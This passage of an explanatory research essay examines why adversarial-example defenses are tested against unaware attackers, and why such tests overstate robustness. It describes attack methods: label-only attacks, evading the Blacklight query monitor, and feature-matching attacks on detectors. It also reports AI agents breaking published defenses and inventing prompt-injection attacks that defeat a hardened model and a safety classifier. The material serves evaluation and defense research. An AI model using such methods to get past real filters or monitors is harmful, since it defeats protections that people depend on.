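For HGD at a limit of 4/255, $q-p$ was about 0.75. If adapting costs \$10,000 and each success is worth \$1, adapting pays for itself after about 13,300 attempts. That would deter someone trying to get one photograph past a filter, but not a spammer sending millions of messages.

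None of this makes the oblivious attacker in the MagNet and HGD tests realistic. Real attackers seem nearly the opposite, with little access to the classifier but willing to try things until something works. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams that finished first and third used 320 and 608 queries. They adapted their attacks using only their knowledge of phishing, without computing gradients.

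Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing. These streamers crop the picture or film a television screen to evade software that checks for copyrighted video. Viewers don't mind, so the streamers have no reason to keep the changes small. A defense that removes faint perturbations would be irrelevant, whether or not the streamers knew about it.

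### How ignorance ends

Gilmer and colleagues also explain why an unaware attacker is easy to stop. An attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model always produces the same distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. Once the procedure depends on the defender's model, there is no fixed distribution to learn.

Attackers also tend to all learn about a defense at once, because only one of them has to incur $A$ if that attacker shares the result. Pavlovic's example is DVD copy protection. Every disc had to contain its own decryption key to play, so the protection consisted of hiding where the key was. Programmers reverse-engineered the scheme to play DVDs on Linux and distributed the software, and the industry pursued them in court for years. Pavlovic accepts that obscurity wears out in this way and has to be renewed, and he regards security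 in general as that kind of continuing process. A company can perhaps keep renewing the obscurity of a product it updates often, but a published defense with a fixed design is not renewed.

An attacker may not need a leak. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues study attacks that use only the label the system returns. Such an attack typically starts from an image that already has the label the attacker wants, then moves it toward the original photograph while checking that the label stays the same. The attacker doesn't need a description of the defense, because each label the system returns already reflects what the defense does. Given enough queries, these attacks can be as effective as white-box ones.

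A defender can respond by monitoring queries. Blacklight, a defense from 2022, looks for inputs that are suspiciously similar to earlier ones. An attack called OARS evaded it by using each rejection as feedback. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to tune an attack as it ran. The tuned attack evaded Blacklight without needing the rejections. They also built a defense that adapts in the same way, and it withstood OARS. They conclude that monitoring is necessary, but that adaptive attackers will inevitably evade it unless it adapts too.

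They reply to Apruzzese and colleagues that "real attackers will compute gradients after all". They mean the gradients that the attacking program uses to improve its own behavior, which it can estimate from the system's responses. Their experiments show that an outsider could do this, which is enough to undermine a claim of security, regardless of how many attackers will.

Security also depends on how much the system reveals. In Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, several layers contribute to the decision, the first ones block large-scale querying, and the result is delayed, so an attacker learns little from each attempt. Limiting feedback probably protects a system better than hiding its design, and it still works after the design becomes public.

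### What adapting now costs

Obscurity protects a defense most when few people can work out an attack and their time is expensive. AI agents are changing both conditions. *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, tests whether a language model can break image defenses without help. It includes 51 defense implementations taken from research code and 24 that Google researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. The agent receives the code and must write a program that produces adversarial images. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on those images is less than half its accuracy on clean images. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported stronger results in the final version that July.

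| Date | Agent | Research code broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| July 2025 | Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

A success on this benchmark is not always a definitive break, because some implementations were simplified or poorly tuned. The models might also have memorized published attacks on some of the defenses, although giving an agent the attack paper in March did not help much.

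Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research defenses to run in the required form, and obtained gradients for 22. In March, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. The outdated software at least partly protected these defenses, and a more capable programmer would get past it.

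The March runs cost between \$0.51 and \$3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At the higher price, one run against each of the 211 published defenses would cost less than \$800, though many of the defenses would be hard to get working. If an attacker needed ten runs at \$3.74 each to break HGD, $A$ would fall from \$10,000 to about \$37. With the other earlier figures unchanged, adapting would pay off after 50 attempts instead of 13,300.

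By 2026, agents were inventing attack algorithms as well as applying known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received more than 30 existing attacks on language models and a program for scoring new ones, then worked in a loop without supervision. Their best method succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The best earlier automated method had a success rate of 82%. The agents reached 80% against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens for unsafe requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

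Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning earlier attacks, and the agents did much worse without the library of prior methods. This weakens the argument that a defense is safe because attackers have limited ingenuity. If new attacks are usually rearrangements of old ones, a program can now supply some of the ingenuity that the defender assumes attackers lack.

These agents had full access to the models they attacked, so the results don't show what happens when the defense is secret. *AutoDojo* (2026) comes closer to that case. Its automated attacker can't see the model's internals and learns only whether each prompt injection worked, as any outside user could, and it needs few queries to adapt. Some defenses still protected against it, especially those that rely on the design of the whole system. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026)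 went further by having many agents exchange notes while they searched for attacks.

Defenders can use the same automated searches. *Claudini* recommends them as the minimum test for any new defense, which would make it much harder to justify testing only against attackers who don't know the defense exists.

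## Did evaluation guidelines end the practice?

Evaluation guidelines did not completely end the practice. By 2020, nearly all new image defenses at the leading conferences came with some kind of adaptive test, but many of these tests were too weak to find the defenses' flaws. In 2026, some researchers were still publishing results based mainly or entirely on oblivious attacks.

### What the 2019 guide asked for

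Carlini and colleagues called the adaptive evaluation the most important section of any paper that proposes a defense. They said researchers should identify the attacks that could defeat their defense and show that all of them fail. Running published attacks with default settings isn't enough, because their designers tuned them on earlier defenses. An adaptive attack needs access to the whole defense and often needs a new loss function.

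Much of the guide explains how to notice when an attack has failed because of the evaluator's own mistake. If doubling the number of steps makes an attack more successful, the original attack stopped too early. Allowing more distortion should never make an attack less successful. MagNet's results against the iterated $L_2$ attack on CIFAR-10 fail this check. The guide also keeps oblivious attacks as a check, because a white-box attack that succeeds less often than an oblivious one needs fixing.

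Carlini and colleagues also asked authors to count the best attack on each image, instead of the best attack overall. Let $s(a,x)$ be 1 if the defended system withstands attack $a$ on image $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. They wanted the first of these two figures, not the second:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \min_{a}\; s(a,x) \qquad\text{and not}\qquad \min_{a}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; s(a,x)$$

Suppose two attacks each fool a system on 40% of images, with no image in common. Robust accuracy is 60% against either attack alone, but 20% against an attacker who can use both. Meng and Chen reported MagNet's accuracy against each of ten attacks separately, and the lowest figure on CIFAR-10 was 76.3%. If all ten attacks used the same images, the share classified correctly under every attack could be anywhere from 3% to 76.3%, depending on how much the failures overlapped.

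The guide includes a checklist, but Carlini and colleagues warned against following it blindly. They thought some completely ineffective defenses would probably pass every item, and they noted that some of the strongest known defenses did not.

### Thirteen defenses that had adaptive tests

A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied thirteen recent defenses, each illustrating a different idea. All had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. The study reports on every defense originally selected, so the results were not filtered for successful attacks. All thirteen defenses were presented as robust to white-box attacks, and almost all had been tested against some adaptive attack in their own papers.

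Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses, reducing most to the accuracy of a baseline model without the defense. They contacted each defense's developers beforehand. All but one group replied, and every group that replied agreed that the attacks worked.

According to the study, the share of defenses with adaptive tests rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The 2017 and 2018 figures come from earlier re-evaluations of only about ten defenses each, so the exact rates are less certain than the trend. The rise began before the 2019 guide appeared, so the guide can't explain all of it.

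Papers now included adaptive tests, but the tests were weak. Researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without asking what needed to change for their own. Many of their loss functions also measured an attack's success poorly, so an attack could maximize the loss and still miss adversarial examples. The attacks that broke these defenses were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers.

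One of the thirteen, *k-Winners-Take-All*, keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the output can change abruptly and the gradient is little help in finding adversarial examples, as the designers intended. But the adversarial examples still exist, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attack that uses only the network's outputs can sometimes find them when gradient descent can't.

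One attack that often succeeded against detectors picks a natural image from another class and alters the attacked image until both produce similar activations in one of the network's inner layers. A detector that examines that layer then has little basis for flagging the altered image.

They also found that combining a defense with adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. If the defense keeps the attack used in training from reliably finding adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

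None of this required new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem lay in the method. They suspected that papers on broken defenses were partly responsible, because these papers usually showed only the final attack and not how researchers had found it. They also insisted that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but AI agents have since weakened that claim.

The practice continued after the guidelines were published. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-tested nine defenses that adjust the input or the network while classifying, and found that every original paper had overestimated its defense's accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that the standard AutoAttack tests succeeded at most 52% of the time on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, while an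 attack adapted to the defense succeeded more than 85% of the time. The standard tests therefore made the defense look over three times as robust as it was.

### Detectors and graph networks

Purely oblivious testing continued in research on detectors. In their 2021 review, Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors on four datasets and assumed throughout that the attacker knew nothing about the detector. The labels on their results, such as "white-box", describe only the attacker's knowledge of the classifier.

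The table shows average detection rates for four of the detectors in the "white-box" tests. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The NIC detector checks whether the activations in each layer, and the changes from one layer to the next, look normal.

| Detector | False alarms | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
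| MagNet, reconstruction error only | Under 1% | 78.7% | 10.1% | 40.4% | 1.2% |
| Feature squeezing | About 5% | 94.6% | 43.9% | 35.1% | 28.6% |
| LID | 1% to 11% | 76.1% | 67.1% | 58.5% | 45.9% |
| NIC | About 10% | 99.8% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 100% |

The detectors' false-alarm rates differ too much to rank them fairly, and MagNet's row leaves out its reformer. Still, three of these detectors missed many attacks on photographs even though the attacker wasn't trying to evade them. NIC did much better, but the benchmark didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it. Aldahdooh and colleagues were aware of this problem. They cite Carlini and Wagner's attacks on ten detectors and conclude that no robust detector exists yet.

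The clearest count comes from research on *graph neural networks*, which classify items using the links between them, such as scientific papers linked by citations. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defenses from major conferences and journals and found that virtually none had faced an adaptive attack. Before running any experiments, they chose seven to re-test. Most were no better or only slightly better than an undefended network. One defense simplifies the graph to filter out typical attacks. When the attackers accounted for the simplification and altered the graph after training, the defense's accuracy fell to 9%.

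Nobody seems to have published a similar count for image defenses since 2020, and individual papers on image detectors give mixed evidence. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The detector measures how well an image fits ten captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and combines the scores into one. The main experiments use seven attacks, all designed to fool the classifier without taking CLIP into account.

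An adaptive attacker would add the detection score $s$ to the objective, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_{x' \in B}\; L(f(x'), y) - \lambda\, s(x')$$

An attack on the detector would be easy to set up, because CLIP is public and the attacker can differentiate through it. It might well work, because the detector relies on invisible changes to an image measurably shifting CLIP's output, and an attacker could try to shift that output back with equally small changes.

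Other recent detector papers include such attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) test attackers who take the detector into account, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) argues that a credible evaluation must attack each detector directly. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports the robust accuracy of the detector and classifier together under an adaptive attack. Adding the detector to an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy from 55.9% to 83.1%. With a much weaker classifier, it rose from 6.8% to 77.4%, so nearly all the robustness came from the detector. Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detectors they examined, so a gain of 70 points needs confirmation from someone outside the team.

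### Purification and the cost of exact gradients

The modern relatives of MagNet's reformer are *diffusion purifiers*. They add noise to an image and then remove it in many small steps, using a network trained to generate images. Their designers usually do run adaptive attacks, but often with approximate gradients, because an exact gradient has to pass back through every step. If $x_t$ is the image with $t$ steps still to go, the chain rule gives

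$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}$$

The usual software keeps every step's intermediate calculations in memory, which quickly becomes too much. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, save only the image and the random noise at each step. They then work backward through the steps, redoing them one at a time to compute each gradient. This is slower, but the memory needed for gradients no longer grows with the number of steps.

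They used this method on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. DiffPure, a well-known purifier, had reported 70.6% robust accuracy under an attack with approximate gradients. With exact gradients, this type of purifier reached 42.8%. A second type fell from a published 54.7% to 35.3%.

Randomness complicates these comparisons, since a purifier may misclassify an image on one run and get it right on the next. An evaluator who stops at the first failure will overstate how good the attack is. Du and colleagues therefore ran each finished image through the purifier 50 times and averaged the outputs. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two other re-evaluations of diffusion models. One estimated robustness at 45.8%, and the other, which controlled the randomness, put it at 16.8%. The original figure was very likely much too high, but the estimate of how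 much robustness is left depends on how the evaluator treats the random draws.

Adaptive tests of newer purifiers vary in quality. *NADD* (2026) averages its attacks over 20 random draws. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) discusses approximating the gradient with a substitute for the full process, because an earlier approximation tended to overestimate robustness. In November 2026, Lin and colleagues ran the convergence check that the 2019 guide recommends, extending their attack from 60 to 180 steps and adding a restart on a sample of 20 web pages. The sample is small, but one purifier lost only 2.5 points of accuracy while another lost 15, so the shorter attack had made the second look considerably stronger than it was.

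### The same habit with language models

Defenses for language models mostly try to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, and prompt injections. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, write that many academic evaluations in this area use non-adaptive attacks. Their team at Google DeepMind tested eight defenses against both static and adaptive attacks. For the static attacks, they optimized the malicious text against an undefended Gemini model and then tried it on the defended versions, which is effectively an oblivious attack. For the adaptive attacks, they optimized the text with the defense in place.

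Several defenses that did well in the static test did worse in the adaptive one. Across three attack methods and eight defenses, the adaptive attack matched or beat the static one in 16 of 24 cases. The adaptive attack did worse in the other eight, probably because the defended model gave its search a poor signal, so the static test was still useful as a check.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defenses and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. They consider adaptive testing in this field worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. Many researchers test defenses with a fixed set of malicious prompts that worked on an older model, so the attacks predate the defense and often weren't made for the model it protects. Others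 run a general-purpose attack with little computing power.

### Why the practice lasts

The best-documented reason the practice continues is the effort needed to attack a specific defense. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first working attack on one graph defense and three days for another. For diffusion purifiers, the main difficulty is the amount of computing required. *Keep It Real* describes a successful attack that occupied two A100 data-center processors for two days. Another attempt took about 2,000 hours of processor time, which ruled out further experiments. With language models, Nasr and colleagues blame the lack of good automated attacks. Skilled people still find weaknesses that programs miss, but they are expensive to employ.

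The effort of testing is a better explanation for the approximate gradients in purification research than for the missing test of a fast detector. Krakover and colleagues' detector takes about nine milliseconds per image, so attacking it should take little computation. A defense's developers also already have its code, whereas the researchers who re-tested a group of defenses in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them, according to the 2019 guide.

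There is also good, though less direct, evidence that benchmarks encourage static tests. Eight detectors are easiest to compare in a table if all are tested on the same images, but an adaptive attack has to be different for each. Aldahdooh and colleagues released their testing framework and a website where others can add detectors, which makes it convenient to compare detectors against oblivious attacks. Tests of language models reuse old prompts for the same reason.

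The evidence about reviewing is circumstantial. All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed review at top conferences, as had many of the 49 graph defenses. Reviewers evidently accept papers with weak adaptive tests or none. But most rejected papers aren't public, so it's hard to tell how often reviewers ask for better tests and get them. Outside checks are also scarce. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-evaluated defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

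Confusing labels may let weak tests go unnoticed, but nobody appears to have measured this. The labels are still confusing. Krakover and colleagues call their detector "completely black-box" because it has no access to the classifier, and they call most of their attacks "white-box" because the attacker does have access to it. Readers can't tell from either term whether the attacker knew about the detector.

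## What can be inferred from a result against an unaware attacker?

If an unaware attacker succeeds within the stated distortion limit, the defense is weak, because an attacker who knows about it can submit the same images. If the unaware attacker fails, we know only that those images failed, and the defense's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to the measured figure. The HGD denoiser, for example, had 75.2% accuracy when attackers ignored it and 0% when they ran PGD through it.

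*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that attacks and defenses are held to unequal standards. An attack paper need only break one version of one model under favorable conditions, while a defense has to hold up across models, datasets and adaptations. The criticism is fair when readers take one narrow break as proof that a whole family of defenses fails. But the asymmetry is unavoidable when a paper claims security, because that claim covers every allowed attack.

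Passing a test against an unaware attacker is some evidence that a defense is sound. Sound defenses always pass, so the strength of that evidence depends on how often weak ones also pass. Of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke, six had already done much worse than advertised against an unaware attacker. Counting the other four as passes gives a very rough pass rate of 40% for weak defenses. If 5% of new defenses are sound, then about 12% of those that pass at that rate are sound. If 95% of weak defenses pass, the figure is barely above 5%. The higher pass rate is probably closer to the true one for published defenses, since few researchers would publish a defense that failed their own test.

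Defenses against prompt injection have had the same problem. Several scored well on a fixed benchmark that, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), "did not measure what it was taken to measure".

### The bound depends on the attack

A defense's accuracy against an unaware attacker is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, but an attacker who is just as unaware can get a much lower bound by using a different attack. MagNet's bound on MNIST was about 90% with the Carlini-Wagner attack and about 10% with EAD.

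Even the way an attack program returns its results can affect how robust a defense appears. SODEF is a defense that passes a classifier's internal features through a differential equation designed to damp small disturbances. Its designers built one version on an adversarially trained classifier and tested it partly with images that AutoAttack had made against that classifier alone. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* repeated this test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The original classifier kept 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, and SODEF kept 60.9% on the transferred images, an apparent gain of seven points.

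AutoAttack returns the original photograph when it can't fool the classifier, so more than half of the "adversarial" images were unaltered. It also stops once the label is wrong instead of making the classifier more confident in the wrong answer, and barely misclassified images transfer poorly to other models. The researchers therefore ran a variant of PGD on every image, using three loss functions that kept pushing the classifier toward a wrong answer. SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below that of the classifier it was supposed to improve. Both attacks generated their images using the same classifier, and neither took SODEF into account.

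An attack can also have full access to the defended network and still not be adaptive, because its objective is wrong for the defense. Some recent defenses add "dummy" classes to a classifier. An image assigned to a dummy class does the defender no harm, but a standard attack counts any class other than the true one as a success and stops there. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that standard tests severely overestimate the robustness of these defenses as a result.

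### A cheap first screen

Testing against an unaware attacker works well as a screen because one set of adversarial images can test many defenses and a failure is conclusive. Carlini and Wagner tried two of the ten detectors they studied on CIFAR-10, although the designers had claimed robustness only on MNIST. To catch 70% of the adversarial images, the detectors had to reject 40% of normal ones. Carlini and Wagner considered this a failure in itself, and they found it without designing an adaptive attack.

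Testing against a weak attack is a poor way to screen defenses. The same two detectors caught nearly 100% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends making transferred examples on a source model as similar as possible to the defended one, and choosing examples that the source model misclassifies with high confidence. It also suggests trying an adversarially trained source model, and examples that fool several models at once. None of these steps requires knowing how the defense works.

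Testing a defense against an unaware attacker first can save work only if the defense fails. A defense that passes still needs to be tested against an attacker who knows about it, because only that test could support a claim of security.

### A baseline for what adaptation adds

The difference between a defense's accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know about it and its accuracy against one who does estimates how much an attacker gains by learning about the defense. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, reports both figures for CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. AutoAttack, run without knowledge of the defense, reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%. DiffPure classified 89.6% of the same attacked images correctly, about the same as its 89.0% on clean images. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of DiffPure, reduced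 its accuracy to 70.6%, a gap of 19 points.

That gap is a minimum. A better adaptive attack would lower the second figure and leave the first unchanged:

$$\text{RA}_{\text{oblivious}} - \text{RA}_{\text{measured adaptive}} \;\leq\; \text{RA}_{\text{oblivious}} - \text{RA}_{\text{true}}$$

When Du and colleagues attacked this type of purifier with exact gradients, accuracy fell to 42.8%, which would widen the gap to about 47 points. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for a DiffPure variant under an attack that uses smooth, low-frequency changes, but that attack doesn't keep to a standard norm limit, so its result shouldn't be used to calculate the same gap.

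Comparing a static attack with an adaptive one best shows the effect of knowing about the defense when the attacks differ only in that knowledge. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static attack on each defense with the most successful adaptive attack. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defenses was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the adaptive average was 11.5 points higher. However, the static attacks were fixed templates, so some of the increase may come from searching harder rather than from knowing about the defense. The Gemini team's method separates these two effects better because the static attacks were also optimized, but against an undefended model.

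Static scores were also a poor guide to choosing a defense. On Qwen3-4B, some of the defenses with the lowest attack success rates under static attacks had rates of up to 50% under adaptive attacks, which is worse than average.

### A check on the adaptive attack

An adaptive attack should normally do much better than one that ignores the defense. If the results are close, the defense may only look strong because the adaptive attack was weak. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in the evaluation of *Mixup Inference* (2019).

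This defense blends the input $x$ with random images $s_k$ that the classifier puts in other classes, and averages the classifier's answers on the blends:

$$\hat{z}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z\big(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)s_k\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, blending shrinks the attacker's perturbation to 60% of its size. It also moves the image a long way from the point where the attacker computed the perturbation. The main results are for attackers who were unaware of this. The strongest version was built on an adversarially trained classifier, with these results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

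| Test | Accuracy | Gain over the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, under attack | 42.5% | – |
| With Mixup Inference, oblivious attack | 63.3% | 20.8 points |
| With Mixup Inference, original adaptive attack | about 57% | about 14.5 points |
| With Mixup Inference, corrected adaptive attack | 43.9% | 1.4 points |

The oblivious and original adaptive results differ by only about six points, which Tramèr and colleagues called a red flag. They read the source code because the paper described the adaptive attack inconsistently. The attack ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. If one run makes a pixel brighter and another makes it darker by the same amount, the average leaves the pixel unchanged.

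The corrected attack computed the gradient of the loss on $\hat{z}(x)$, so every step took all the blends into account. It ran for 50 steps and drew new random images at each one. This removed nearly all of the defense's benefit, and Tramèr and colleagues thought that more steps or restarts would probably lower accuracy further.

If an adaptive attack does about as well as an unaware one, the adaptive attack isn't necessarily weak. The defense may have no effect, which leaves the attacker nothing to adapt to. In the re-evaluation of SODEF, the final figure came from the transferred attack, which had already brought accuracy below that of the original classifier.

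A wide gap between the oblivious and adaptive results does not guarantee that the adaptive attack was good either. DiffPure's designers also ran Square Attack, which uses no gradients and left accuracy at 85.4%. Their adaptive attack lowered accuracy more than Square Attack or the oblivious attack did, as expected, but a later attack using exact gradients lowered it much further.

Comparing attacks image by image can reveal failures that their average success rates hide. Suppose the oblivious and adaptive attacks each fool the system on 40 of 100 images, but 15 of the oblivious attack's successes are on images where the adaptive attack failed. The averages look consistent, yet the adaptive attack missed at least 15 adversarial examples it could have found. The 2019 guide recommends looking at such images for a common cause.

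Tramèr and colleagues advise putting results against unaware attackers in an appendix, and DiffPure's designers put theirs there. This seems right, because the results are mainly useful to someone checking the evaluation.

### Does stopping naive attackers have practical value?

Athalye and Carlini argued that any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place. But many attackers aren't serious, and a defense that stops most of them may be worth having. If a share $p$ of attacks are adaptive, expected robust accuracy is

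$$E(p) = (1-p)\,\text{RA}_{\text{oblivious}} + p\,\text{RA}_{\text{adaptive}}$$

In laboratory tests, HGD's accuracy was 75.2% against unaware attackers and 0% against informed ones. If $p$ is the probability that an attacker is informed, HGD's expected accuracy is 67.7% at $p = 0.1$ and 37.6% at $p = 0.5$, two values chosen only for illustration. A hypothetical defense with 50% accuracy against all attackers would do better than HGD once $p$ exceeded $1 - 50/75.2$, or about a third. Below that, HGD would have the higher average accuracy, despite offering no security against informed attackers.

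HGD also lowered clean accuracy (accuracy on normal photographs) by only half a point, from 76.7% to 76.2%, and raised accuracy on attacks by unaware attackers from 14.5% to 75.2%. If a tenth of attacks are adaptive and succeed with or without HGD, it improves overall accuracy when more than about one input in 110 is an attack. A more robust classifier that lost several points of clean accuracy would improve overall accuracy only if attacks were far more common. The 2019 guide similarly notes that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable when attacks are very rare and errors on them do little harm.

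The calculation can mislead in several ways, such as when $p$ counts attackers instead of attacks. Suppose 1% of attackers adapt, and each sends 100 times as many images as each of the others because the attack keeps working. About half of all attacks are then adaptive, so HGD's expected accuracy is about 37%. Using the share of attackers would give 74%.

The value of $p$ does not stay fixed either. Once someone shares a working attack, others can use it without understanding the defense. If $p$ goes from 5% to 90%, HGD's expected accuracy falls from 71% to under 8%, even though the defense is unchanged. AI agents could make $p$ rise faster, since those tested by Carlini and colleagues could already break some published defenses without help. An operator who chose HGD because $p$ was low would have to keep measuring $p$, which is difficult because the system does not detect successful attacks.

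The average is also the wrong measure when a single success does most of the harm. Suppose ten independent attackers each try once, and each has a 10% chance of being adaptive. Even if the defense stopped every unaware attacker and no adaptive one, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Expected accuracy would be 90%, but for a face-recognition lock or a malware filter guarding a company's network, the 65% matters more. Improving the defense against unaware attackers can't reduce that figure, because in this example those attackers never get through.

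The average is a useful measure where harm adds up in small amounts, as with bulk spam, mass-produced fake accounts or reposts of banned pictures. A filter that removes two thirds of this material prevents about two thirds of the harm, and human reviewers or later filters can catch some of the rest. The operator can also replace the filter when it stops working.

Even there, HGD's 75.2% is probably the wrong number to use in the formula, because real attackers seldom resemble the unaware attacker in the tests. The operator needs the filter's accuracy on the altered pictures that people upload.
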